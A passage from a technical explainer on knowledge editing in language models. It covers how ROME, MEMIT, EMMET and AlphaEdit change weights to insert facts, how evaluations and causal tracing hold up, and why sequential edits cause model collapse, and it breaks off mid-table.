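The other two tests check whether the model still names Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, after the edit, and whether the edit also works for an alias such as "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% for every model and editor. But this alias contains the original name, which probably makes it easier than "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

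Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had recalled the necessary facts before the edit. The low scores in the last row are especially worrying because the model already knew these facts about the subject, and ROME should have left them unchanged.

In 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, the model avoided answering in 45% of cases, with phrases such as "unknown" or "a mystery". It gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%, and the original object in only 20.5%.

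Leaving out unsuccessful edits makes it harder to compare editors. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that between 18 and 99 of 100 edits succeeded, depending on the condition. The other scores are then based on different sets of facts, and an editor that fails on the hard facts may look better because they are excluded.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can combine an edited fact with others. If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British Prime Minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Each question in their main dataset depends on a chain of two to four facts, up to four of which are edited to be false. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact before editing, and counted a question as correct if the model answered any of its three wordings correctly.

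Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly. After ROME edits, it gave the correct new answer to only 7.4%, even though it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts when asked about them directly. For 84.6% of the questions, it could recall every fact in the chain when asked about each one separately. After MEMIT edits, it recalled 96.2% of the edited facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions correctly.

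Having the model write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9%, about half of what the unedited model scored when it did the same. This may help because the reasoning puts more names into the text. For example, one question asks where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The edit to the university's location depends on the university's name, which the question doesn't mention but written reasoning can.

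### Are the expected answers fair?

One reply to these results is that nobody knows exactly what should follow from a false fact. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller the NBA's most valuable player of 1998 instead of Michael Jordan. It is unclear whether the edited model should then output that Miller played for the Chicago Bulls, or that the Bulls never reached the finals.

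If this ambiguity explained the failures, edits that insert true facts should do better than edits that insert false ones. RippleEdits contains 2,000 true facts newly added to the Wikidata knowledge base. When MEMIT inserted these into GPT-2 XL, the model's accuracy on their logical consequences was 21.8%. For false facts, it was 58.4% when Cohen and colleagues picked subjects at random and 6.7% when they picked popular ones. So the subject's popularity seems to matter at least as much as whether the fact is true.

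Cohen and colleagues also put the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. LLaMA then scored 29 points higher on average than after a ROME edit. It could evidently work out many of the expected answers, so ambiguity isn't the main reason for ROME's failures. Ambiguity is a more plausible explanation for failures on the logical consequences, where GPT-3 scored only 31% to 69% even with the new fact in the prompt. In a sample of 100 questions, it declined to answer 49.

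Nishi and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by inventing a small world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three different circular orders. Each fact states which entity lies one to four steps from another in one of the circles. They trained a two-layer transformer on these facts, then used ROME's method to edit some of the facts from one circle, with facts from another circle used to protect the model's existing knowledge. They tested the edited model on the third circle, whose facts the edits should not have changed.

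The edits distorted the model's representations of entities that they didn't target, and sometimes destroyed the circular structure entirely. Factual recall and reasoning also got worse. The distortion was greater when the new object was farther from the old one in the circle. Similar distortions occurred in pretrained models, for example in how Llama represents the days of the week.

### Which facts an edit damages

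Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, also used an artificial world, with 200 entities and 50 relations. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture and 6, 12 or 24 layers until each recalled about 99% of the facts. After a ROME edit, the models still correctly answered at least 99% of questions about the same relation but a different subject. They correctly answered between 17% and 57% of questions on other facts about the edited subject.

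CounterFact tests for damage to facts that share a relation with the edited fact but have different subjects, which is where ROME causes the least damage. This may be the most important result for interpreting ROME's original scores. Cohen and colleagues found much the same weakness in a model trained on ordinary text, where only 37.6% of the tested facts about the edited subject survived.

ROME's formula again partly explains this, because other facts about the subject use nearly the same key. In one six-layer model, the update was on average five times as strong for facts with the same subject as for facts with the same relation. But in the 24-layer model that lost the most facts about the edited subject, the ratio was only 1.25, so the strength of the update can't fully explain the loss.

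An edit was more likely to damage the model's knowledge of other facts about the same subject if their relation was similar to the edited one. By this pattern, changing a person's birthplace would be more likely to damage knowledge of their place of death than of their profession.

Takahashi and colleagues also asked which edits cause the most damage. In a network where a few entities have many connections, as in real life, the loss of accuracy correlated strongly with the edited subject's number of connections (0.82 to 0.94). This is partly expected, since an edit can damage more facts when the subject has more of them. In a network with more evenly spread connections, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.33. Every name in these experiments was a single token, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary language models.

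### How scoring can flatter an edit

Yang and colleagues, whose free-answer tests lowered ROME's efficacy scores on zsRE and CounterFact, also built their own test, QAEdit, for *The Mirage of Model Editing*. It contains 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They used edits to correct the answers a model had got wrong. ROME's success rate in Llama-3-8B was 98.7% under the usual scoring, but 69.1% when the model generated its answers freely.

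The paper's main comparison, about 96% against 38.5%, shows a larger gap because it averages results from six editors, one of which almost never succeeded under free generation. ROME reached 58.5% in that test on Llama-2.

Teacher forcing means giving the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer as it predicts each later one. In one QAEdit question, the model must name Grete Stern's husband, Horacio Coppola. With teacher forcing, the model receives "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola", even if it would have started with a different name.

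Yang and colleagues tested the effect of each scoring choice using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. The table shows ROME's success rate as the scoring rules become more realistic. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Scoring | Question alone | With task instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct earlier tokens supplied, answer cut at the target length, matching tokens counted | 98.5% | 93.0% |
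| The model continues from its own tokens | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| Another language model judges the answer | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 47.8% | 55.6% |

Teacher forcing alone therefore adds only 2 to 8 points for ROME. Cutting off the answer has a much larger effect, because edited models often keep writing after the right words. One model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", but then said that April 1st ends on April 2nd. Repetition is a defect but doesn't mean that the model lacks the new fact, whereas a contradiction suggests that the edit is unreliable.

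Free generation has since become more common in evaluations. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats it as a core metric, on the grounds that many editors do well with teacher forcing and much worse without it.

### Specificity over all possible answers

Specificity scores that rely on a fixed correct answer have a related problem. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama-3-8B model 2,000 of the zsRE questions that researchers use to detect side effects. Another language model judged that Llama's answers matched the dataset's on only about 33% of the questions.

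Even for that third, the model's output matched the dataset's exact wording only 0.5% of the time. Scoring token by token with teacher forcing gave 40.6%, but it also gave 37.6% on the questions where Llama disagreed with the dataset, so it is a poor measure of whether the model knows a fact. One reason is that the start of an answer can be enough to predict the rest. Given "Massachusetts", a model will often continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

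Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's output probabilities at the end of the question before the edit with those after it. The comparison needs no reference answer and is similar to the divergence measure in CounterFact+. It can detect a change even when the top answer stays the same, and it doesn't penalise the edited model for errors the original model also made.

KLOD (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), a fine-tuning method, uses such a comparison in training as well as evaluation. It raises the probability of the new answer only up to a threshold, 85% in the main experiments, and is designed to keep the relative probabilities of all other tokens the same.

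For example, suppose a model gives Seattle a probability of 60%, Tacoma 30% and Paris 10%, and an edit raises Paris to 90%. If Seattle falls to 6.7% and Tacoma to 3.3%, Seattle is still twice as likely as Tacoma, and KLOD applies no penalty. If Seattle falls to 1% and Tacoma to 9%, their order reverses, and the training penalises the divergence between the distributions before and after the edit, excluding Paris, which is about 0.93.

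Jeong and colleagues took their measurements after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, so their figures include damage accumulated over many edits as well as the side effects of each one. On unrelated CounterFact prompts, the divergence at the answer was 13.9 for ROME, 10.1 for LocFT-BF, a strong fine-tuning method, and 1.1 for KLOD. KLOD's low figure is not surprising, because its training directly penalises changes of this kind. But KLOD also scored much higher than LocFT-BF on ordinary specificity (44.8% compared with 1.9%), though lower on generalisation (47.4% compared with 55.8%).

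## Does causal tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that, on average over many facts, the layers with strong tracing effects were also good layers to edit. This leaves open whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J and found almost no connection.

### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

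They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

Each P is the probability of the true object, and each layer's score is its highest value at any token. The peak layer varied widely between facts. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but many facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

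Hase and colleagues then used ROME to insert a false object at layer 6, its default for GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers from the first to the last. They measured success as a share of the largest possible increase in the new object's probability:

rewrite score = (P\*(new) − P(new)) / (1 − P(new))

If tracing finds where a fact is stored and that is the best place to edit it, the two scores should rise together. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

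A regression led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variance must come from failures at layer 28, the last one tested. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other tested layer, which left tracing little to predict there. However, tracing did hardly better on generalisation, where the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. For specificity, the figures were 1.1% and 1.5%, so neither the layer nor the tracing effect predicted it well.

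The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for another method of locating facts, which sets internal vectors to zero. This may be because facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces. For these facts, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%.

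### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing measures what restores a true answer, while a ROME edit inserts a false one. Their results might not match because the tasks differ, so Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit. The table uses their example prompt, about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The last column shows how many percentage points tracing added to the variance explained by the choice of layer. Each figure is the highest among four editors: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five.

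| Edit | Input | Goal | Most that tracing added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection (the usual edit) | Normal prompt | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
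| Fact forcing | Prompt with noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" more probable | 3.2 |

The result for erasure is probably the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with deleting it.

Only fact forcing showed a visible link, and only with fine-tuning. Tracing added 3.2 points for five-layer fine-tuning and 2.7 for one-layer fine-tuning, but less than one point for ROME and MEMIT. Fact amplification has the same goal as fact forcing and differs only in the input, so the noise must be responsible for the link. In fact forcing, the edited weights have to help the model recover "Spain" from a noisy subject, as a restored state does in tracing.

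Tracing therefore gives a little information about where to make an edit that repairs the damage done by the noise, but this kind of edit has little practical use. Even here, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the traces.

### Overriding a fact without finding it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Each layer adds to a running total, so a large enough change at one layer could outweigh the rest. They hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They do not test this, and they note that it is hard to square with later layers depending on the right input from earlier ones, which suggests that where information enters should matter.

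ROME's procedure makes overriding easy because neither the search for the memory value nor the formula checks whether the matrix helped to produce "Seattle". A successful edit at layer 18 shows that layer 18 can change the answer, but not that the old fact was stored there. Evidence of storage would at least require the same edit to work less well at other layers.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for a different behaviour, the truthfulness of Alpaca-7B. They used probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors) to pick the 16 of 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at each of these heads made the model more truthful, while doing so at random heads often had no noticeable effect.

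When Wang and Veitch optimised the edits by training, random sets of heads often worked as well as the 16, so the earlier result is weaker evidence than it seemed that those heads are special. Of 24 random heads they tried one at a time, five worked as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. These experiments concerned truthfulness rather than factual recall, but ROME also optimises its memory value by gradient descent, so we should be similarly cautious about what its success at a layer shows.

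### What tracing gets right

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP can store any fact equally well. If so, differences between the traces of individual facts shouldn't predict where an edit will work, and the near-zero correlations are expected.

The average trace was still useful for predicting that edits would work in early-to-middle MLPs and at the last token of the subject. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of these MLPs, and that ROME does better on average at this token than at others. The prediction about the token seems more valuable, because it wasn't obvious that an edit should take effect before the model has read which fact the prompt is about.

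The prediction about layers is less useful because researchers can find a good layer by trying the edit at each one, though the prediction does shorten that search.

Traces of single facts may also be too unstable to predict edit success well. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few examples, but if a measure varies this much with the wording, it will correlate poorly with edit success even if it matters where a fact is stored. The GPT-J experiment is therefore strong evidence against choosing a layer by tracing the fact, but weaker evidence that where the fact is stored is irrelevant.

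*Moir* (2026), an editing method, still uses average traces to choose a block of neighbouring layers for each model. The traces peaked at layer 8 in the base version of Qwen3 and at layer 14 in the instruction-tuned version, so a default layer may not suit even a closely related model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) instead chooses layers by their gradients, which measure how strongly small weight changes would affect the old and new answers.

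Tracing had a small advantage in one direct comparison. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing traced layers in Gemma 3 with editing the last three layers. Traced layers had slightly higher efficacy (95.2% against 94.8%) and did better on a fine-grained test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%), but worse on the matching test of specificity (17.4% against 19.8%). The last three layers are a weak baseline, though, because they come after the layers where ROME usually works. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that average traces matched edit success closely in one diffusion language model but poorly in another.

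### Tracing and editing without attention

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried both causal tracing and ROME on Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Mamba has no attention or MLPs. It reads text in order and carries information forward in an internal state that it updates at each token.

Each Mamba layer has three matrices that ROME could edit. W_a feeds the path that carries information between tokens. W_g feeds a gate, which controls how much of that information passes through. W_o turns the gated result into the vector that the layer adds to the running total.

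Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b. They corrupted each prompt by swapping the subject, as Zhang and Nanda had recommended. The map had the same two regions as in GPT: the last token of the subject in early-to-middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in late layers.

Causal tracing gave less clear evidence about which matrix to edit. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, restoring MLP outputs had an effect at the last subject token but not at the end of the prompt. No component of Mamba showed this pattern. The gate came closest, which suggested editing W_g, but its effects were weak. The output of W_o had strong effects in both regions, and freezing it at its corrupted values did the most damage at the last subject token. The freezing test is somewhat biased towards W_o, though, because freezing its output also blocks the other two paths.

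They then ran ROME on 2,000 CounterFact records, editing each matrix at different layers. All three matrices gave high overall scores over a range of early-to-middle layers, and W_o worked best. Edits to W_g suddenly got worse at some middle layers, and edits to W_a generalised poorly in early layers. For W_g and W_o, generalisation fell after about layer 43. This is close to layer 46, after which the trace showed almost no effect at the last subject token.

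These results suggest that causal tracing can identify the token and a broad range of layers, but that editing experiments are needed to find the best matrix to edit. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the token is the same in both architectures because a model that processes text from left to right can first identify the subject at the subject's last token, making it a natural point to retrieve facts about the subject. They tested only one Mamba model, so this remains a conjecture.

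### Editing where the model looks up the fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that measure a component's effect on the final answer, such as causal tracing, from methods that identify the stage at which the model looks up a fact. The second, finer kind of localisation may matter more for choosing where to edit. MLPs in the lookup stage add properties such as an athlete's sport, and later components extract the one that the prompt requires, much as Meng and colleagues hypothesised. Editing the later components could change the answer to one kind of prompt but leave the old fact available to others.

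They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact and a set of 1,567 athletes from three sports. To find the lookup stage for the athletes, they trained probes to read the correct sport from each layer's hidden states. They chose the MLPs where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, at layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so Guo and colleagues first found the components that affected the answer directly, then the MLPs that affected it through those components.

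Guo and colleagues edited the model by fine-tuning only the selected parts, not with a closed-form update. They used the same number of trainable weights for the lookup, tracing and random selections. They trained the model to give the new answers, give the correct answers for other facts, and predict ordinary text well.

All the selections did about equally well on the prompts used in training, which fits the GPT-J results, but they differed when the format changed to multiple choice. After edits that gave 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, the models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others.

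In a related experiment, they trained the model to forget that basketball players play basketball. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Part of the model trained | Old answer, original prompt | Old answer, multiple choice | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
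| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Causal tracing does very badly here, but training the whole model scores within nine points of training only the lookup MLPs on multiple choice. Much of the difference between the two kinds of localisation is therefore due to causal tracing being a poor guide to where to edit.

To check whether the old facts were gone, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers came back after edits to traced components, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Training the whole model or random parts of it was competitive with editing the lookup layers on this test. On CounterFact, no more than 7% came back whichever components were edited, so the test didn't show which choice was better.

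In models edited at the traced components, probes also recovered the old sport from the early layers with close to 100% accuracy. This is partly unavoidable, because changing a late layer can't affect the layers before it, and in Gemma-7B tracing had picked mainly later MLPs.

The experiments support locating a stage of recall that many facts share, not a separate layer for each fact. It is unclear how far this applies to ROME. ROME uses a formula to change one matrix, while the lookup selection for CounterFact contained more than a billion weights across several layers. Guo and colleagues also didn't test whether a rank-one edit in the lookup layers would still hold when the question is multiple choice.

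## Many edits: MEMIT, AlphaEdit and model collapse

ROME inserts one fact at a time. To insert thousands, one can compute a single weight change for all of them (batch editing) or edit the same model repeatedly (sequential editing). Sequential editing suits practical use better because new facts keep arriving, but it can cause model collapse, in which the model loses its general language ability. Even a single edit with ROME's original code could cause collapse.

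### Inserting a batch of facts

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to edit facts in batches. Earlier editing methods had handled a few dozen facts, and the largest test the paper cites had 75.

Let W be the matrix to edit and W' = W + Δ the edited one. The columns of K₀ are the preserved keys, the sample of memory keys whose outputs should stay the same. The columns of K and V are the memory keys and memory values of the new facts. ROME requires the new key to return its value exactly. MEMIT drops this condition and instead minimises the total squared error on old and new pairs together:

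‖W'K₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖W'K − V‖²

Let R = V − WK be the gaps between the values the matrix should return for the new keys and those it returns now. The sum is then

‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖ΔK − R‖²

Its derivative with respect to Δ is zero when

ΔK₀K₀ᵀ + (ΔK − R)Kᵀ = 0

With C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ, this gives the MEMIT update:

**Δ = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + C₀)⁻¹**

Each new fact adds a column to K and to R, and the formula stays the same for any number of columns.

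As with ROME, Meng and colleagues estimate the average of kkᵀ from a sample of inputs to the layer, but they multiply it by a weight λ to get C₀. Increasing λ gives more weight to preserving the old outputs relative to storing the new facts. A typical value is 15,000.

Even so, the old keys don't overwhelm a new fact. For a single new key k, the edit closes a fraction s / (1 + s) of the gap, where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. The average of s over the sampled keys is the number of entries in a key divided by λ. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 entries, so s is about 0.96 for a typical key and the edit closes about half of the gap. It closes more if the new key points in a direction that is rare among the preserved keys.

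### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT also edits several layers, whereas ROME edits one. Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-J and found that the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 jointly mediated recall at the last token of the subject. These MLPs all add their outputs to the same running total, so each can supply part of a new fact. Several small changes should disturb the model less than one large change.

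For each fact, MEMIT and AlphaEdit first use gradient descent to find a target vector z. If z replaces the hidden state after layer 8 at the last token of the subject, the model gives the new object. ROME finds a new MLP output instead.

The program then edits the layers from the bottom up. At layer 3, it computes a batch update that should supply one sixth of the gap between z and the current hidden state h at layer 8. This changes the inputs to all the layers above, so the program runs the model again and measures the keys and the remaining gap afresh. Layer 4 should supply one fifth of that gap, layer 5 one quarter, and so on until layer 8, which should supply whatever is left. If L is the last edited layer, the share at layer l is

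(z − h) / (L − l + 1)

If every update hit its target, each layer would contribute one sixth of the change. Least-squares updates usually fall short, so the later layers also make up for part of what the earlier ones missed.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J as a batch, and ROME to insert the same facts one after another. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the right answer was the model's top prediction.

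| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| ROME | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

MEMIT's specificity is almost the same as the unedited model's, though the unrelated questions in zsRE barely detect moderate damage. ROME's specificity of 0.9% does show that the model has collapsed, because it fails nearly all of these easy questions. Even simple fine-tuning did much better. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because it applied its training objective once to the whole set of facts.

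MEMIT uses a different formula from ROME and edits several layers instead of one. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, restricted MEMIT to one layer and compared it with ROME on 1,000 single CounterFact edits. The two methods' overall scores were nearly identical: 89.6 for ROME and 89.5 for MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, 92.3 for both in GPT-J, and 91.7 for ROME and 90.9 for MEMIT in Llama-2-7B.

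Editing several layers matters only for large batches. With a single layer, MEMIT worked on batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, and more layers helped with larger batches. In Llama-2-7B, the single-layer limit was 256 facts, and more layers didn't raise it.

*PMET* (2023) refines how MEMIT finds its target hidden state, which combines the contributions of attention and the MLPs. PMET optimises these contributions together but as separate vectors, then uses only the MLP vector to update the MLP weights. The reasoning is that attention mostly extracts knowledge in general ways and stores few facts, so its weights don't need to change. The average gain on zsRE was only 0.4%.

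### ROME, EMMET and AlphaEdit as limits of one objective

MEMIT, ROME and two later editors all solve versions of the same problem. Gupta and colleagues showed this for ROME and MEMIT, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, extended it to AlphaEdit by giving each part of the objective its own weight:

λ₁‖ΔK − R‖² + λ₂‖ΔK₀‖²

From here on, C₀ is simply K₀K₀ᵀ, without a weight. If ε = λ₂/λ₁, the solution is

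Δ = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + εC₀)⁻¹

and a standard matrix identity turns it into

Δ = R (KᵀC₀⁻¹K + εI)⁻¹ KᵀC₀⁻¹

As λ₁ grows without limit, ε goes to zero and any error on the new facts becomes unacceptable. The update becomes

Δ = R (KᵀC₀⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC₀⁻¹

This is EMMET, which Gupta and colleagues introduced to insert a whole batch of facts exactly. When the batch contains one fact, KᵀC₀⁻¹K is a single number and the formula reduces to ROME's.

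Exact insertion is unreliable when the new keys resemble one another, because KᵀC₀⁻¹K is then nearly singular and small rounding errors can become large errors in the weights. It is also impossible in general when there are more keys than entries in each key. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so 10,000 keys can't all be linearly independent, and a matrix can't usually map them exactly to 10,000 arbitrary values.

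Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of KᵀC₀⁻¹K. This is the same as setting ε to 0.1 in the formula above, so the working version of EMMET is MEMIT's formula with a different weight on the preserved keys. As expected, the two performed similarly in batches of up to 10,000 edits.

As λ₂ grows without limit, any change to the preserved outputs becomes unacceptable, so ΔK₀ must be zero. Such an edit can act only in the null space, the input directions in which a weight change has no effect on the preserved keys. *AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced this constraint for language models, using a matrix P that removes from a vector everything outside the null space:

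Δ = R KᵀP (K KᵀP + μI)⁻¹

The constant μ ensures that the inverse exists. Since PK₀ = 0, the preserved outputs stay exactly the same whatever the new facts are.

However, C₀ may have no null space. A strict null-space edit is possible only if C₀ has no inverse, whereas ROME and EMMET need it to have one. Gupta and colleagues point out that C₀ is invertible in GPT-2 XL once the sample contains 6,400 independent keys, which in practice it always does. AlphaEdit therefore has to relax the constraint by treating directions in which the preserved keys have only small components as part of the null space.

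### The two-dimensional example again

The earlier example started with the 2×2 identity matrix and an edit that should send (1, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose the preserved keys are now (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then C₀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), while KKᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).

With equal weights, KKᵀ + C₀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so Kᵀ(KKᵀ + C₀)⁻¹ = (2/3, −1/3). The gap is R = (−1, 1). Multiplying R by this row vector and adding the result to the identity gives a matrix with rows (1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 2/3). The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (1/3, 2/3), only two thirds of the way to the target.

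| Weight ε on the preserved keys | Output for (1, 0), target (0, 1) | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 (ROME, EMMET) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 3/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 1 (equal weights) | (1/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 4/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| 8 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 1.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Unlimited (strict projection) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

With equal weights, all three outputs miss their targets by the same distance. Strict projection permits no edit, because (1, 1) and (0, 1) together span the plane, which leaves no null space.

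If only (0, 1) needs protection, the horizontal direction is free. A strict null-space edit can then send (1, 0) exactly to (0, 1) and leave the output for (0, 1) unchanged, but it moves the output for (1, 1) to (0, 2). The guarantee covers only the preserved keys and their linear combinations.

### Collapse after one edit

A single ROME edit can ruin a model. The edited model typically repeats one word over and over, fails at other tasks and can't recall earlier edits. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues call such edits "disabling edits" and attribute them to the mismatched keys in ROME's released code.

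ROME's formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive. With k for the averaged key and b for the key from the bare prompt, the code instead computes

Δ = (v − Wb) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹b)

If k and b are very different, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the update very large. For example, let C be the identity, k = (1, 0) and b = (0.01, 1). The denominator is then 0.01, while kᵀC⁻¹k would be 1, so the update is 100 times as large for a gap of the same size.

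The usual tests can miss this mistake. Multiplying the faulty Δ by b gives exactly v − Wb, so the edited matrix still returns the chosen value for the bare prompt. Efficacy can therefore be nearly perfect even when the update has damaged much of the model's behavior on other text.

*KnowledgeDebugger* tests three new examples on GPT-2 XL. An edit that placed China in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity 50-fold. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. In that edit, the denominator and the size of the update were both about a thousand times outside their normal range. Two equally false edits, which placed Sri Lanka south of Australia and made Paris the capital of Germany, did not cause similar damage.

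The examples follow earlier research, which found that collapse occurs when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. "China" is such a subject, whereas "Sri Lanka" has more than one token and "Germany" came after "The capital of". A likely explanation is that a first token has no preceding context until a random prefix is added, so its bare key and its averaged key can differ far more than those of other subjects.

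This may also explain why Gupta and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, found disabling edits with CounterFact but not with zsRE. They note that CounterFact uses false facts, unfinished statements and one-word answers, but don't determine which difference matters. The position of the subject seems a good candidate, since zsRE's prompts are questions, which rarely begin with their subject.

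Using one kind of key throughout makes the updates orders of magnitude smaller. Gupta and colleagues call the version with averaged keys r-ROME and the version with bare keys p-ROME. They made the same 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J twice, first each on a fresh copy of the model and then in sequence. The figures are percentages.

| Version | Specificity, separate edits | Efficacy, in sequence | Generalisation, in sequence | Specificity, in sequence |
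| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original code | 75.8 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 80.6 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 80.0 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

The correction prevents sudden collapse but not gradual damage. r-ROME's specificity is 21 points lower when edits are made in sequence than when they are made separately, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the updates keep growing and performance on other tasks still declines. ROME's failure after 10,000 zsRE edits also suggests a cause other than disabling edits, since Gupta and colleagues found none in that dataset.

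### Why a long sequence of edits goes wrong

Liu and colleagues used MEMIT and AlphaEdit to make CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Both methods failed within about 2,000 edits. The edits stopped working, and the model could no longer tell positive from negative film reviews. Batch editing still worked with 10,000 facts, so the number of facts alone can't explain the failure.

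They explain the difference by how the total weight change grows. Let Δ_t be the total change after t edits, k_t the new key and r_t its gap, measured with the original weights. The sequential rule that reproduces the MEMIT batch solution at every step is

Δ_t = Δ_{t−1} + (r_t − Δ_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ A_t⁻¹

where A_t is C₀, with its weight, plus the sum of kkᵀ over all the edits so far. The term Δ_{t−1}k_t is the change that earlier edits already make to the output for the new key. Subtracting it prevents the new edit from making the same change again.

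Existing editors omit parts of this rule. According to Liu and colleagues, AlphaEdit protects the keys of earlier edits by including them in A_t but doesn't subtract Δ_{t−1}k_t, and repeated MEMIT edits do neither.

The proof that the growth bounds are tight uses a matrix with a single entry. The only preserved key is 1, and every edit has a key of 1 and the same gap, set here to 1. The ideal total change is therefore close to 1.

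| Sequential rule | What happens at edit t | Total change after 10,000 edits | Upper bound on the size of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
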